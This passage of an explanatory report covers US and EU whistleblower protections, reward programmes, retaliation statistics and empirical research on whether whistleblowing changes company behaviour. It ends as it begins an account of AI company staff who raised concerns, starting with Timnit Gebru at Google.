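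State laws can be broader than federal ones. California protects employees who report a breach of any law or regulation, either internally or to a government agency. Illinois also protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even when the employer has broken no law. This could protect an engineer who reports that a legal product is dangerous.

### How a retaliation claim works

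The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, handles retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws. The employee must first have made a protected disclosure. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers listed companies and their contractors, that means reporting what the employee reasonably believes, even if mistakenly, to be shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of securities rules.

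An employee can report to a manager, a federal agency or Congress, but the act does not protect leaks to the press. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, whom the company had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper. The act also does not protect a report just because it describes a danger to the public. Frances Haugen's concerns about teenagers would not have qualified unless she linked them to investors, as her lawyers did in their complaints to the SEC.

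The filing deadline can be very short. Six environmental laws, including the Clean Air Act and the Toxic Substances Control Act, allow 30 days. The period starts when the employer announces its decision, even if the job ends later. An engineer whose manager tells her on 1 March that her job will end on 31 March must file by 31 March, her last day at work. Under Sarbanes-Oxley she would have 180 days, until 28 August.

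She must then connect the report to the punishment. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the report only has to be a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the decision alongside any other reasons. Few managers admit to retaliation in writing, so employees often rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a dismissal soon after the report or a sudden run of bad appraisals.

The employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Sarbanes-Oxley requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases. If the company said it dismissed the engineer for missing deadlines, its defence would be strong if it had also dismissed colleagues with similar records who had reported nothing, and weak if it had kept them. Employees have a harder case under the environmental statutes. They must show that the report was a motivating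 factor in the decision, and the employer only has to show that it would probably have done the same without the report.

An employee who wins can get their job back and recover lost pay and legal costs. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which protects people who report breaches of securities law, lets them sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and recover twice their lost pay.

Most other claims start with OSHA. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, describes how OSHA investigates them. Investigators check that the complaint meets the legal conditions, ask the employer for its side, let the employee reply, and then interview witnesses and read documents. Under Sarbanes-Oxley and the environmental statutes, either side can then ask for a full hearing before an administrative judge.

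Some laws also let employees move a slow case from the department to federal court, which lawyers call a kick-out. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, they can do this after 180 days without a final decision. Walter Tamosaitis, the Hanford engineer, used a similar right under a nuclear safety law. A judge threw out his case against URS, but an appeals court revived it and ruled that he could have a jury. URS then settled, five years after taking him off the project. John Barnett couldn't move his case against Boeing to federal court because the aviation law he relied on doesn't allow it.

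### Two Supreme Court rulings

Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres. He told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him soon afterwards. He sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC, and he had not. Sarbanes-Oxley would have covered his internal report, but he had missed its filing deadline.

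Most employees go to a manager first. Under the ruling, if their employer fires them before they contact the SEC, they have only the weaker remedies and shorter deadline of Sarbanes-Oxley.

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage securities for UBS, a Swiss bank. He told his manager that traders were pressing him to slant it, and UBS fired him in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that they must find an intent to retaliate. The 2024 decision in *Murray v. UBS* then went in Murray's favor.

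The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the decision, but not that the manager felt any hostility. A manager can break the law even by moving a whistleblower to a job without reporting duties because she might be happier there.

The appeals court overturned the verdict again in February 2025, this time because of how the judge had explained "contributing factor" to the jury. Murray still had no final judgment in his favour thirteen years after his dismissal, despite his win in the Supreme Court.

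### How often employees win

The law professor Richard Moberly examined the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley claims in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). OSHA found for the employee in 3.6% of the cases it decided, and employees won 6.5% of their appeals to administrative judges. Moberly blamed strict readings of the law more than weak evidence. Officials rejected many claims because the employee had filed late or worked for a company the law didn't cover. He also thought OSHA often demanded too much proof of causation.

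The rate has not improved since. In May 2026, the latest outcomes for each law on OSHA's statistics page were from fiscal 2023. The table combines six years for Sarbanes-Oxley and the environmental laws because OSHA decides few of those cases each year.

| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 | Environmental statutes, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld by OSHA | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1%) | 11 (4%) |
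| Settled | 868 (24%) | 156 (19%) | 59 (21%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59%) | 466 (58%) | 173 (62%) |
| Moved to federal court | 42 (1%) | 89 (11%) | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15%) | 83 (10%) | 35 (13%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 | 278 |

OSHA upheld about 2% of the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints it decided between 2018 and 2023, excluding settlements and withdrawals, as Moberly's figure appears to do. Across all the laws, the number of complaints it upheld fell from 44 in 2018 to 23 in 2023, although it closed more cases.

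Employees who get anything usually get a settlement. That was already true in 2007, when 21% of complaints ended in the employee's favour, nearly all through settlements, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO thought the true figure might be 19% because OSHA had recorded some settlements wrongly. The share was little changed in 2023, at 24%.

These percentages cover only complaints that OSHA accepted for investigation. In fiscal 2025 it received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases, according to OSHA's budget request for 2027. The totals also reflect factories and building sites more than technology companies, because about three quarters of the cases closed in 2023 concerned workplace safety.

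### Weak law or weak claims

Employees' advocates see the low success rates as a sign of weak enforcement. In 2020 NELP, an American workers' rights group, examined 1,744 retaliation complaints related to COVID-19. OSHA had dismissed or closed 54% of them without investigating. It had resolved only 2%, but the data covered about four months, too short for most investigations to finish.

OSHA is also slow. Its rules allowed 90 days for an investigation, but in 2018 it took 272 days on average to reach a decision, according to Ogletree Deakins, another employers' law firm. Delay hurts the employee more than the company, because witnesses leave and the employee may have no salary. OSHA cut the average age of its open cases from 187 days in fiscal 2024 to 151 in fiscal 2025, but its whistleblower staff shrank from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2026.

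The other explanation is that many complaints are weak. Filing is free and doesn't require a lawyer, so people who have just lost a job have little reason not to try. Some of them will have mistaken an ordinary dismissal for retaliation. The Merit Systems Protection Board suspected this of some federal employees it surveyed. Others may have suffered real retaliation for a report that no federal law protects.

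Settlements also remove many of the strongest claims before OSHA can rule on them. A company with a damaging email in its files has good reason to pay before an investigator finds it. The 0.6% is therefore much lower than the share of complaints with merit. The 24% that settled is not a reliable estimate of that share either, because a company may pay a small sum to end a weak case. The statistics do not include settlement amounts, so these cases cannot be separated out.

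Moberly's study is the most useful evidence here because he read the decisions and recorded why employees lost. An employee who missed a deadline may still have suffered real retaliation, so Moberly's findings favour the explanation that employees lost the early Sarbanes-Oxley cases because the law was weak. The findings can't show how many of those employees would have won on the facts.

The burden of proof is probably not the main obstacle, because an easier test of causation has not produced a visibly higher success rate. OSHA upheld 1% of complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and 4% under the environmental statutes, which make causation harder for employees to prove. However, the comparison rests on only 20 successful complaints, and employees who meet the environmental statutes' 30-day filing deadline may be unusually well advised.

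In its 2027 budget request, OSHA proposed moving 24 of its 25 whistleblower laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley and the environmental statutes, to a new Office of Civil Rights within the Labor Department. The new office would take over about 30% of complaints and 38 of the 114 staff. OSHA argues this would speed up workplace safety cases. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* said the department should give OSHA the money to clear its backlog instead of moving cases to a smaller office.

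### Reward programmes

A reward programme pays whistleblowers for information, whether or not they have suffered retaliation. The oldest large one is the False Claims Act of 1863, under which drug industry insiders and Tamosaitis sued. The whistleblower files a lawsuit, which the court keeps sealed, often for years, while the Justice Department investigates. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department joins the case, and 25% to 30% after winning without it.

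The total can be large because the company may have to pay three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. The Justice Department counted 1,297 new whistleblower suits in fiscal 2025, up from 979 the year before. The act covers only fraud against the government, so Tamosaitis could use it over the Hanford plant, but Haugen had no comparable claim against Facebook. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that letting private citizens bring these suits is unconstitutional, and the case went to appeal.

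According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC pays people who volunteer original information about breaches of securities law that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They share 10% to 30% of the money collected. When the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30% to whistleblowers who have done nothing wrong.

The SEC can raise an award if the whistleblower used the company's own reporting system first. It can cut an award if the whistleblower waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal 2025, it did so eight times for delay and four times for taking part. One whistleblower that year qualified for an award but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money.

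| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | almost $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The 2024 figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). A few very large cases distort the totals. In 2023, a single award of $279 million made up almost half of the money awarded.

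The number of tips is even more misleading. The SEC received about 24,980 in fiscal 2024, according to Phillips & Cohen, a whistleblower law firm, and about 27,000 in 2025. But two people sent more than 14,000 of those in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without their tips, the total rose from about 11,000 to 15,000, an increase of more than a third.

Few tips lead to an award. The SEC made awards to 48 people in 2025 and turned down 275. Most of these people had sent their tips years earlier, so dividing 48 by the 15,000 tips does not give a success rate. Still, an employee deciding whether to report cannot count on being paid.

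Smoak, who writes for a firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier with awards, though it still supports the programme. Awards may also stay low because there is less money to share. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, a continued decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Since awards usually come long after the tip, the effect could last for years.

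Two smaller programmes are closer to engineering. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships lets a court give up to half of a criminal fine to the people whose information led to the conviction. Typical cases involve a "magic pipe", which crew fit to pump oily waste into the sea, bypassing the ship's cleaning equipment. A junior engineer, Christopher Keays, found one on the cruise ship Caribbean Princess in 2013, photographed it and left the ship at the next port. Princess Cruise Lines later paid a $40 million penalty, and a judge awarded Keays about $1 million.

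Rewards suit this kind of offence well because it happens far from inspectors and one crew member with a phone can record good evidence. The crew are often foreign workers on short contracts, so a reward may be worth more to them than a right to return to the ship.

Since 2015 a similar law has covered safety defects in cars. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer Hyundai had fired, received more than $24 million in 2021 for reporting engine faults. The regulator must collect more than $1 million in penalties before it can pay anyone, so whistleblowers get no award for a recall alone. Even if Lukasz Krupski's files had caused the Tesla recall, he could not have received an award for it, because it came without a fine.

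### Contracts that obstruct reporting

Employers can also discourage reports by having employees promise to keep quiet, even if the promise is unenforceable. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such promises against whistleblowers, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that employees cannot be sure of this in advance.

An SEC rule from 2011 forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to contact the agency about a possible breach of securities law. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of a contract without proving that the wording silenced anybody. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering contractor KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without permission from its lawyers. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the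 agency themselves.

The rule also applies to private companies. Monolith Resources, an energy technology company, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower reward. The agreements still allowed employees to report to the SEC, but removed a financial incentive to do so.

Trade secret law has a narrower exception. Since 2016, employees have had immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or disclosures about dangers that break no law.

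An employer cannot force a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claim into arbitration under an agreement signed before the dispute. Congress did not extend this ban to retaliation claims under Dodd-Frank, and federal appeals courts have sent such claims to arbitration. An employee with claims under both laws may therefore have to arbitrate the Dodd-Frank claim and pursue the Sarbanes-Oxley claim separately.

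In 2022 Congress restricted arbitration and secrecy agreements in sexual harassment cases, but again mainly for agreements that people sign before a dispute starts. Sarah Wynn-Williams signed her agreement as part of a severance deal, after her dispute with Meta had begun. The SEC's rule protects her right to send the agency a report about China, but it does not give her a right to promote a book.

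### The European Union's directive

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and others who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, transport, the environment and data protection. They must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

The directive has three tiers of reporting. Organisations with at least 50 workers must set up an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and tell the whistleblower within three months what they have done about it. Each country must also name public authorities to receive external reports. Whistleblowers may go straight to an authority, although the directive encourages them to report internally first when that is safe and likely to work.

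Public disclosure is the last tier and has extra conditions. The law protects someone who goes to the press if an authority has failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if going to an authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. The Boeing auditors might have had a case under these rules, though they would have needed to explain why they had not gone to a regulator.

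European whistleblowers also face a lighter burden of proof. Once they show that they made a protected disclosure and then suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted for other, justified reasons. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must first prove that the report contributed to the employer's decision, which can be difficult when the company holds most of the evidence. The directive also bars employers from using contracts to remove these rights, including arbitration agreements signed before a dispute.

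The EU Whistleblower Directive does not require countries to pay rewards, and it covers only breaches of particular EU laws, which leaves out some serious dangers. Countries can offer more protection than the directive requires, so protection still varies across the union.

There is little evidence on how the directive works, partly because most governments missed the December 2021 deadline to write it into national law. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five countries for their delays, including Germany, which was fined €34 million. A 2024 European Commission review found that every country had by then adopted the main provisions, but that several had weakened the conditions for protection or the measures against retaliation.

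More people seem to be asking for help. France's Defender of Rights, an independent official who advises whistleblowers, received 306 requests in 2023, up from 134 in 2022, the year France's stronger law took effect. The increase may reflect publicity for the new law as much as confidence in it, and the figures don't include how the cases ended.

Experience before the directive gives some reason for caution. *Are Whistleblowing Laws Working?* (2021), by the Government Accountability Project and the International Bar Association, found no court decisions in about two fifths of the 37 countries with whistleblower laws that it examined. A presumption in the employee's favour does not help people who cannot afford to go to court. Most of the new national laws are also too recent to show whether the presumption changes who wins.

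### Compensation, deterrence and the choice of recipient

Legal protection compensates whistleblowers slowly and unreliably. About a quarter of the complaints OSHA investigates end with some benefit to the employee, and contested cases can take many years. A reward can be far larger than lost pay, but only a small minority of whistleblowers receive one, and its size depends on how much money the government collects, which may have little to do with what the whistleblower lost.

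There is less evidence that protection deters employers. Reported reprisals against US federal employees rose after Congress strengthened their protection in 1989. Companies pay attention to the risk of a claim. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey, for example, advises them to train managers, consult lawyers early and carefully document decisions that hurt an employee. This might stop a manager from punishing somebody in anger, but it could also help a company better defend a dismissal it has already decided on.

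The law's effect on where people report is easier to see. Tips to the SEC rose by 18% in fiscal 2018, from 4,484 to 5,282. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributed the rise partly to the Somers ruling. This is plausible because the ruling gave employees a strong reason to contact the SEC before or alongside their managers, but a one-year rise could have other causes. Statistical studies have tested whether rewards also bring in better information.

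Deterrence may be weak, but whom an employee tells can decide whether they have any protection, and that choice comes early. Somers lost his Dodd-Frank claim because he had not reported to the SEC before the company fired him. When he chose whom to tell, he may have had no reason to think he needed a lawyer.

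## Statistical studies and experiments on what whistleblowing changes

Court and agency records mostly cover what happens to the whistleblower. Researchers study whether organisations behave better after a disclosure by comparing them with similar organisations where nobody is known to have reported anything, or where reporting was riskier or paid less.

Most of these comparisons use changes over time. If injuries fall from 10 to 7 per 1,000 workers in states that adopt a new protection, and from 10 to 9 in states that do not, the researcher credits the protection with two of the three injuries avoided, assuming both groups would otherwise have improved equally. That assumption is more believable when judges or legislators decided which employers were affected. Employees usually report because of how the company is behaving at the time, so the companies they accuse already differ from others.

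### Companies that employees accuse

*Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) examined American companies whose employees had publicly accused them of financial wrongdoing. Over the five days around the news, the companies' share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market, and by 7.3% when employees alleged that managers had manipulated earnings. Compared with similar companies without such allegations, the accused companies later corrected their accounts more often, faced more shareholder lawsuits and performed worse. They were also more likely to improve their corporate governance.

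A fall in the share price shows that investors expected the allegation to be costly, not that the company changed its conduct. Earlier financial trouble may also explain both the allegation and the poor performance afterwards, because a company in trouble has more reason to manipulate its accounts.

Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* looked more directly at conduct, using complaints to OSHA from employees who said they had suffered retaliation for whistleblowing. Between 2003 and 2010 these complaints involved 317 public companies, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. After the allegations, the companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than comparison companies. The difference lasted for at least two years after the year of the allegation.

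The main weakness is that employees are most likely to complain when misreporting is unusually bad, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nobody complains. A company that knows it is being watched may also learn to hide misreporting better. But some of the comparison companies probably had whistleblowers who never filed a complaint with OSHA, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

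Accounts may improve partly because auditors do more work. Lee and Qin found that companies facing allegations to regulators paid higher audit fees, whether or not the allegations had substance. Among these companies, those whose auditors did more work that year were less likely to have to correct that year's accounts later. A false allegation can also cost an innocent company extra audit fees.

### Penalties in cases with a whistleblower

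A whistleblower could also help regulators build a stronger case. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared SEC and Justice Department cases that involved an employee whistleblower with cases that did not. Companies and their staff paid higher penalties in the whistleblower cases. The predicted penalty for a company that was fined was $30.7 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one. The average prison sentence for guilty executives was 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without one.

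The researchers controlled for many things that affect a penalty, such as how long the violation lasted, how many senior executives were named and whether the company had cooperated. They also found higher penalties where the whistleblower came forward only after the investigation began, so insiders may be useful as witnesses and guides to the documents even when the regulator already knows about the fraud.

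Emre Kuvvet disputed the result in *Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?* (2019). He argued that it depended on the 11 largest outcomes among 1,133 enforcement actions. A doubtful decision about whether one of those cases had involved a whistleblower could therefore change the result, and Call's team had not published how they classified each case. Kuvvet also compared whistleblowers to emergency calls. Serious illnesses lead to more calls and more treatment, but the call does not make the illness serious. Similarly, a large fraud may attract both a whistleblower and a large fine.

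Three of the original researchers replied in *A Response to "Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?"* that their findings did not result from extreme cases alone and that Kuvvet had misunderstood how they identified whistleblowers. An accounting researcher quoted in *What happens when frauds are outed because of whistleblowing?* (2019) said that colleagues shared the concern about extreme cases but did not agree on how to deal with it.

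The size of the effect on company penalties is uncertain. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, an earlier draft by Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), estimated that a whistleblower added $77 million to a company's penalty, while the later figures imply $22 million. The methods differed, but such a large gap suggests that neither figure should be quoted as the value of a whistleblower. The estimate for prison sentences changed much less, from about 22 extra months in the draft to 19 in the later figures. Both versions cover only cases that reached enforcement, so they leave out tips that regulators ignored or found baseless.

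### Hotlines and internal reports

Most whistleblowers never go outside their organisation, so the effect of internal reports matters more than that of SEC cases. It is also harder to study because companies keep the records private. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 public US companies, obtained from NAVEX Global, the largest supplier of whistleblowing hotlines.

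Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 55% of the reports. Business integrity issues such as bribery or false records made up 16%, and workplace safety 8%. Fewer than 1% concerned accounting, although Congress had required public companies to set up these systems specifically for accounting complaints.

Stubben and Welch expected that a large number of reports could mean either that a company had many problems or that it was catching them early. The second explanation fitted better, because companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. In a 2018 draft, companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

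However, well-run companies probably attract more reports and also break the law less often. In a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*, the researchers acknowledge finding that companies with weaker governance and internal controls were less likely to use their hotlines actively. They adjusted for differences they could measure, but no outside event determined which companies received more reports. Installing a hotline therefore may not by itself reduce lawsuits, though a lack of reports is still weak evidence that a company has no problems.

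People who later sued under the False Claims Act describe companies as much less responsive. According to the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues read, companies ignored the problem in most cases, tried to cover it up in 10% and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. These figures rest on the employees' accounts, and an employee whose company fixed the problem would have had little reason to sue.

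### Making it cheaper to lose a job

If fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet, reports should increase when losing a job becomes less costly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in US unemployment benefits. An employee who earns $1,000 a week and would need 26 weeks to find another job would lose $15,600 with a benefit of $400 a week, but $13,000 with a benefit of $500. If the employee sees a 30% chance of being fired for reporting, the higher benefit lowers the expected cost of reporting from $4,680 to $3,900.

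After benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. The rise in violations suggests that the extra complaints were not mostly frivolous. The increase was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This supports the researchers' explanation, although states that raise benefits may also differ from other states in how their economies and labour policies are changing.

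Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied protection from dismissal. American employers can normally fire people for any reason. From the 1970s, judges in many states made an exception for employees acting in line with public policy, which came to include whistleblowing and claiming compensation for a workplace injury. Fifteen states had adopted the exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

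Injury and illness rates fell by 11% to 13% in states that adopted the exception, compared with states that had not yet done so. The drop began the year after adoption and lasted several years. Employers also complied better with safety rules. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the exception accounts for about 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994, or roughly six percentage points of a 41% decline.

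Laws passed by state legislatures had weaker and less consistent effects, except where employers faced heavy penalties for breaking them. Under the judges' exception, a fired employee could win punitive damages as well as lost pay. An employer that breaks the main federal ban on retaliation over workplace safety pays no fine. Weak penalties may help explain why Sarbanes-Oxley had no visible effect on who exposed fraud. Legal protection probably changes an employer's behaviour only if losing a case costs the employer much more than the salary it would have paid anyway.

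The study's main limitation is that the exception protected both whistleblowers and workers who claimed for injuries. Injury claims raise most employers' insurance premiums, so some employers may have improved safety because injured workers became more willing to claim, and not because of whistleblowers. The effect was much larger among unionised employers, where workers had help using their rights.

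### A press release and a million tips

Employees may also stay silent because they do not know where to report or doubt that anyone will act. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) draws on more than a million safety tips sent to OSHA, which issued press releases about violations when the penalty exceeded a set amount. The study compared counties where a press release named a local employer with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small to trigger one.

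After a press release, tips about other workplaces in the same county and industry rose by about 15%, from a low base. The 554 press releases in the study brought in about 400 extra tips over the next six months, after which the effect disappeared. The extra tips came mainly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme or received news coverage. They also came mainly from states with strong unions and from places far from an OSHA office, where inspectors visited less often. Employees mostly reported the kind of hazard the press release had described, which suggests that they had learned what counts as a violation.

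Inspections prompted by tips rose by 14%, and violations and fines rose by 21%. Heese and Leonelli calculate that this amounted to 172 extra inspections and 845 extra violations. These increases are the study's clearest signs that better information helps regulators find real problems.

The evidence on injuries is weaker. The paper reports that injuries fell over the following two years and that the press releases prevented 144 of them. But its printed calculation uses a fall of 0.48%, which gives only one or two injuries prevented. A fall of 48% would give 144, so either the percentage or the total must be wrong. Employers may also have improved safety because they read about a neighbouring employer's fine, even if none of their own staff reported anything.

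### Cash rewards and the threat of being reported

The appeals court rulings that Dey and colleagues studied led to more suits by raising the likely reward. The Justice Department could have dismissed the extra suits quickly if they had been weak, but the average investigation in the affected courts became 36.5% longer, and the department joined a slightly larger share of cases. The researchers take this to mean that the whistleblowers' information was more valuable. Investigations can also take longer because a case is complicated or the department is busy, so the rise in the share of suits that ended in settlement is better evidence of quality.

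Rewards may deter fraud even if nobody claims one, because managers may fear that a colleague will report them. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) tested this for the SEC's reward programme. The programme applied to all listed American companies at about the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. But 17 states and the District of Columbia already had broad false claims laws. If one of their pension funds owned shares in a company, accounting fraud there could count as fraud against the state, and a whistleblower could earn a reward. Managers at those companies already had reason to fear a paid informant, so the new federal programme should have affected them less.

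Berger and Lee's sample covered more than 1,800 companies between 2008 and 2014, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* After the programme began, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at newly exposed companies, compared with those already exposed. The study found no effect on audit fees, so the drop in fraud does not seem to have required more expensive audits.

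Berger and Lee apply a 17% reduction, the middle of that range, to an outside estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud. On those figures, the programme would reduce the number committing fraud from 112 to about 93 in every 1,000. This is a rough illustration, because the researchers could not observe undetected fraud and instead used the F-score, which estimates the risk of misstatement from patterns in a company's published accounts. A company might also get a lower score because its managers disguised fraud more skilfully. Pension funds also choose which companies to own, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers did not weigh the benefits against harms such as false accusations.

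Critics also fear that rewards lead employees to bypass their managers. The False Claims Act data did not support this, but the hotline records offer slight support. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of internal reports after Congress created the SEC programme in 2010. Some employees may have gone to the SEC instead, although the share would also have fallen if complaints about other subjects had grown faster.

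### How groups treat people who report

In laboratory experiments, researchers can randomly assign people to different rules, which is rarely possible with real companies. In *Nobody Likes a Rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2013), participants worked in groups where they could lie for money and report one another for lying. When group membership was fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable.

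The result changed when groups could choose their members. These groups generally shunned people who had reported others, even when nobody in the group lied. Liars could then gather in groups where nobody reported them. If companies work similarly, hiring and team selection could gradually remove the people most likely to speak up, without any manager planning it. The experiment may also explain why shunning was the most common reprisal among American federal employees.

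Paying whistleblowers may make their colleagues more hostile to them. In another laboratory experiment, participants cooperated less with a known whistleblower than with a neutral co-worker, and even less if the whistleblower had received a reward. Hiding the whistleblower's identity removed the extra hostility caused by the reward, but participants then treated all their co-workers as possible whistleblowers and cooperated less with everyone.

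Participants in such experiments risk small sums and usually never meet again, so the experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but not how strong it is among colleagues who have worked together for years.

### Does payment crowd out moral motives?

Economists say payment crowds out a moral motive when offering people money to do the right thing makes them less willing to do it. An engineer who would report a danger out of duty might hesitate if a reward made the report feel like a sale. She might also worry that colleagues and the public would think she did it for the money. Either reaction could offset some or all of the financial incentive.

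Feldman and Lobel (2010) found some support for this in *The Incentives Matrix*. They presented more than 2,000 American employees with imaginary cases of wrongdoing under different legal rules. Offering a reward sometimes made people less likely to say they would report. They concluded that money may be unnecessary or even harmful when the wrongdoing already provokes strong moral feelings. But they measured intentions, not actual reports.

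*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could expose fraud that benefited their firm but harmed the public. In some versions, members of the public could express approval or disapproval. Rewards clearly increased whistleblowing and did not substantially weaken the effect of public judgement. Public judgement encouraged reports when people understood the fraud's harm, but discouraged them when people were less aware of it. An insider who considers reporting a technical danger that few outsiders understand may therefore expect blame instead of thanks.

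The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn argues most strongly for rewards. His firm represents people who seek them, so he has a financial interest in the matter. In *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024), he accepts that some people act purely from ethics, but argues that far more will risk their careers if reporting makes economic sense. He also expects rewards to make society more accepting of whistleblowers, though the experiment on co-workers gives some reason to doubt this, at least inside a workplace.

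The two sides may be describing different people. Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in nearly all of their well-known cases and signs of a financial motive in 27%, even though rewards were rarely available. A reward could discourage a few employees who would have reported without one and still persuade a larger number who would otherwise have stayed silent.

The court comparison is the best evidence on the overall effect because it involves real employers and large sums. Higher rewards brought in more cases there, so crowding out is unlikely to outweigh the incentive in fraud cases. Crowding out is a more serious possibility where the reward is small and the danger is grave, because money then adds little and many people already feel a duty to report.

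### Fraud is easier to measure than danger

Most of this evidence concerns fraud or misreporting, where researchers can count dollars, penalties or corrected accounts. Very little concerns technical dangers such as a faulty flight control system or an unsafe chemical.

The workplace safety studies come closest. But OSHA mostly deals with familiar hazards, such as unguarded machines. These have written rules, and inspectors know what to look for. Injuries are also common enough for researchers to compare their rates. An engineer who warns of a failure that has never happened may have no rule to cite and no inspector able to check the claim.

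Disasters are too rare for the same methods to work well. Suppose 300 companies each have a 1% chance of a major accident in a given year, and whistleblowing halves the risk. The expected number of accidents would fall from 3 to 1.5, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need many years of data, or records of warning signs such as failed tests and near misses, which companies seldom publish.

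Reward programmes may also favour reports of the kinds of wrongdoing that regulators already know how to find. ProMarket published an analysis of more than 5,000 SEC documents covering about 3,149 enforcement actions between 2011 and 2025. The analysts worry that the SEC's programme reinforces the agency's existing strengths while misconduct that is harder to detect receives less attention. Reports of technical dangers would be at a further disadvantage, because there may be no money to recover until somebody has been hurt.

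## The record of AI company staff who raised concerns

Most AI company staff who have spoken out warned of dangers that no written rule covered and few inspectors could have checked. Their cases are recent, so most of the evidence comes from news reports and statements by the staff and the companies, with very little from courts or official investigators.

### Timnit Gebru at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of writing. They warned that the models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text and produced text so fluent that people could mistake it for a sign of understanding.

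Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She asked for an explanation and said that if Google didn't give one, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, but she says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper didn't meet the company's standards and ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias.

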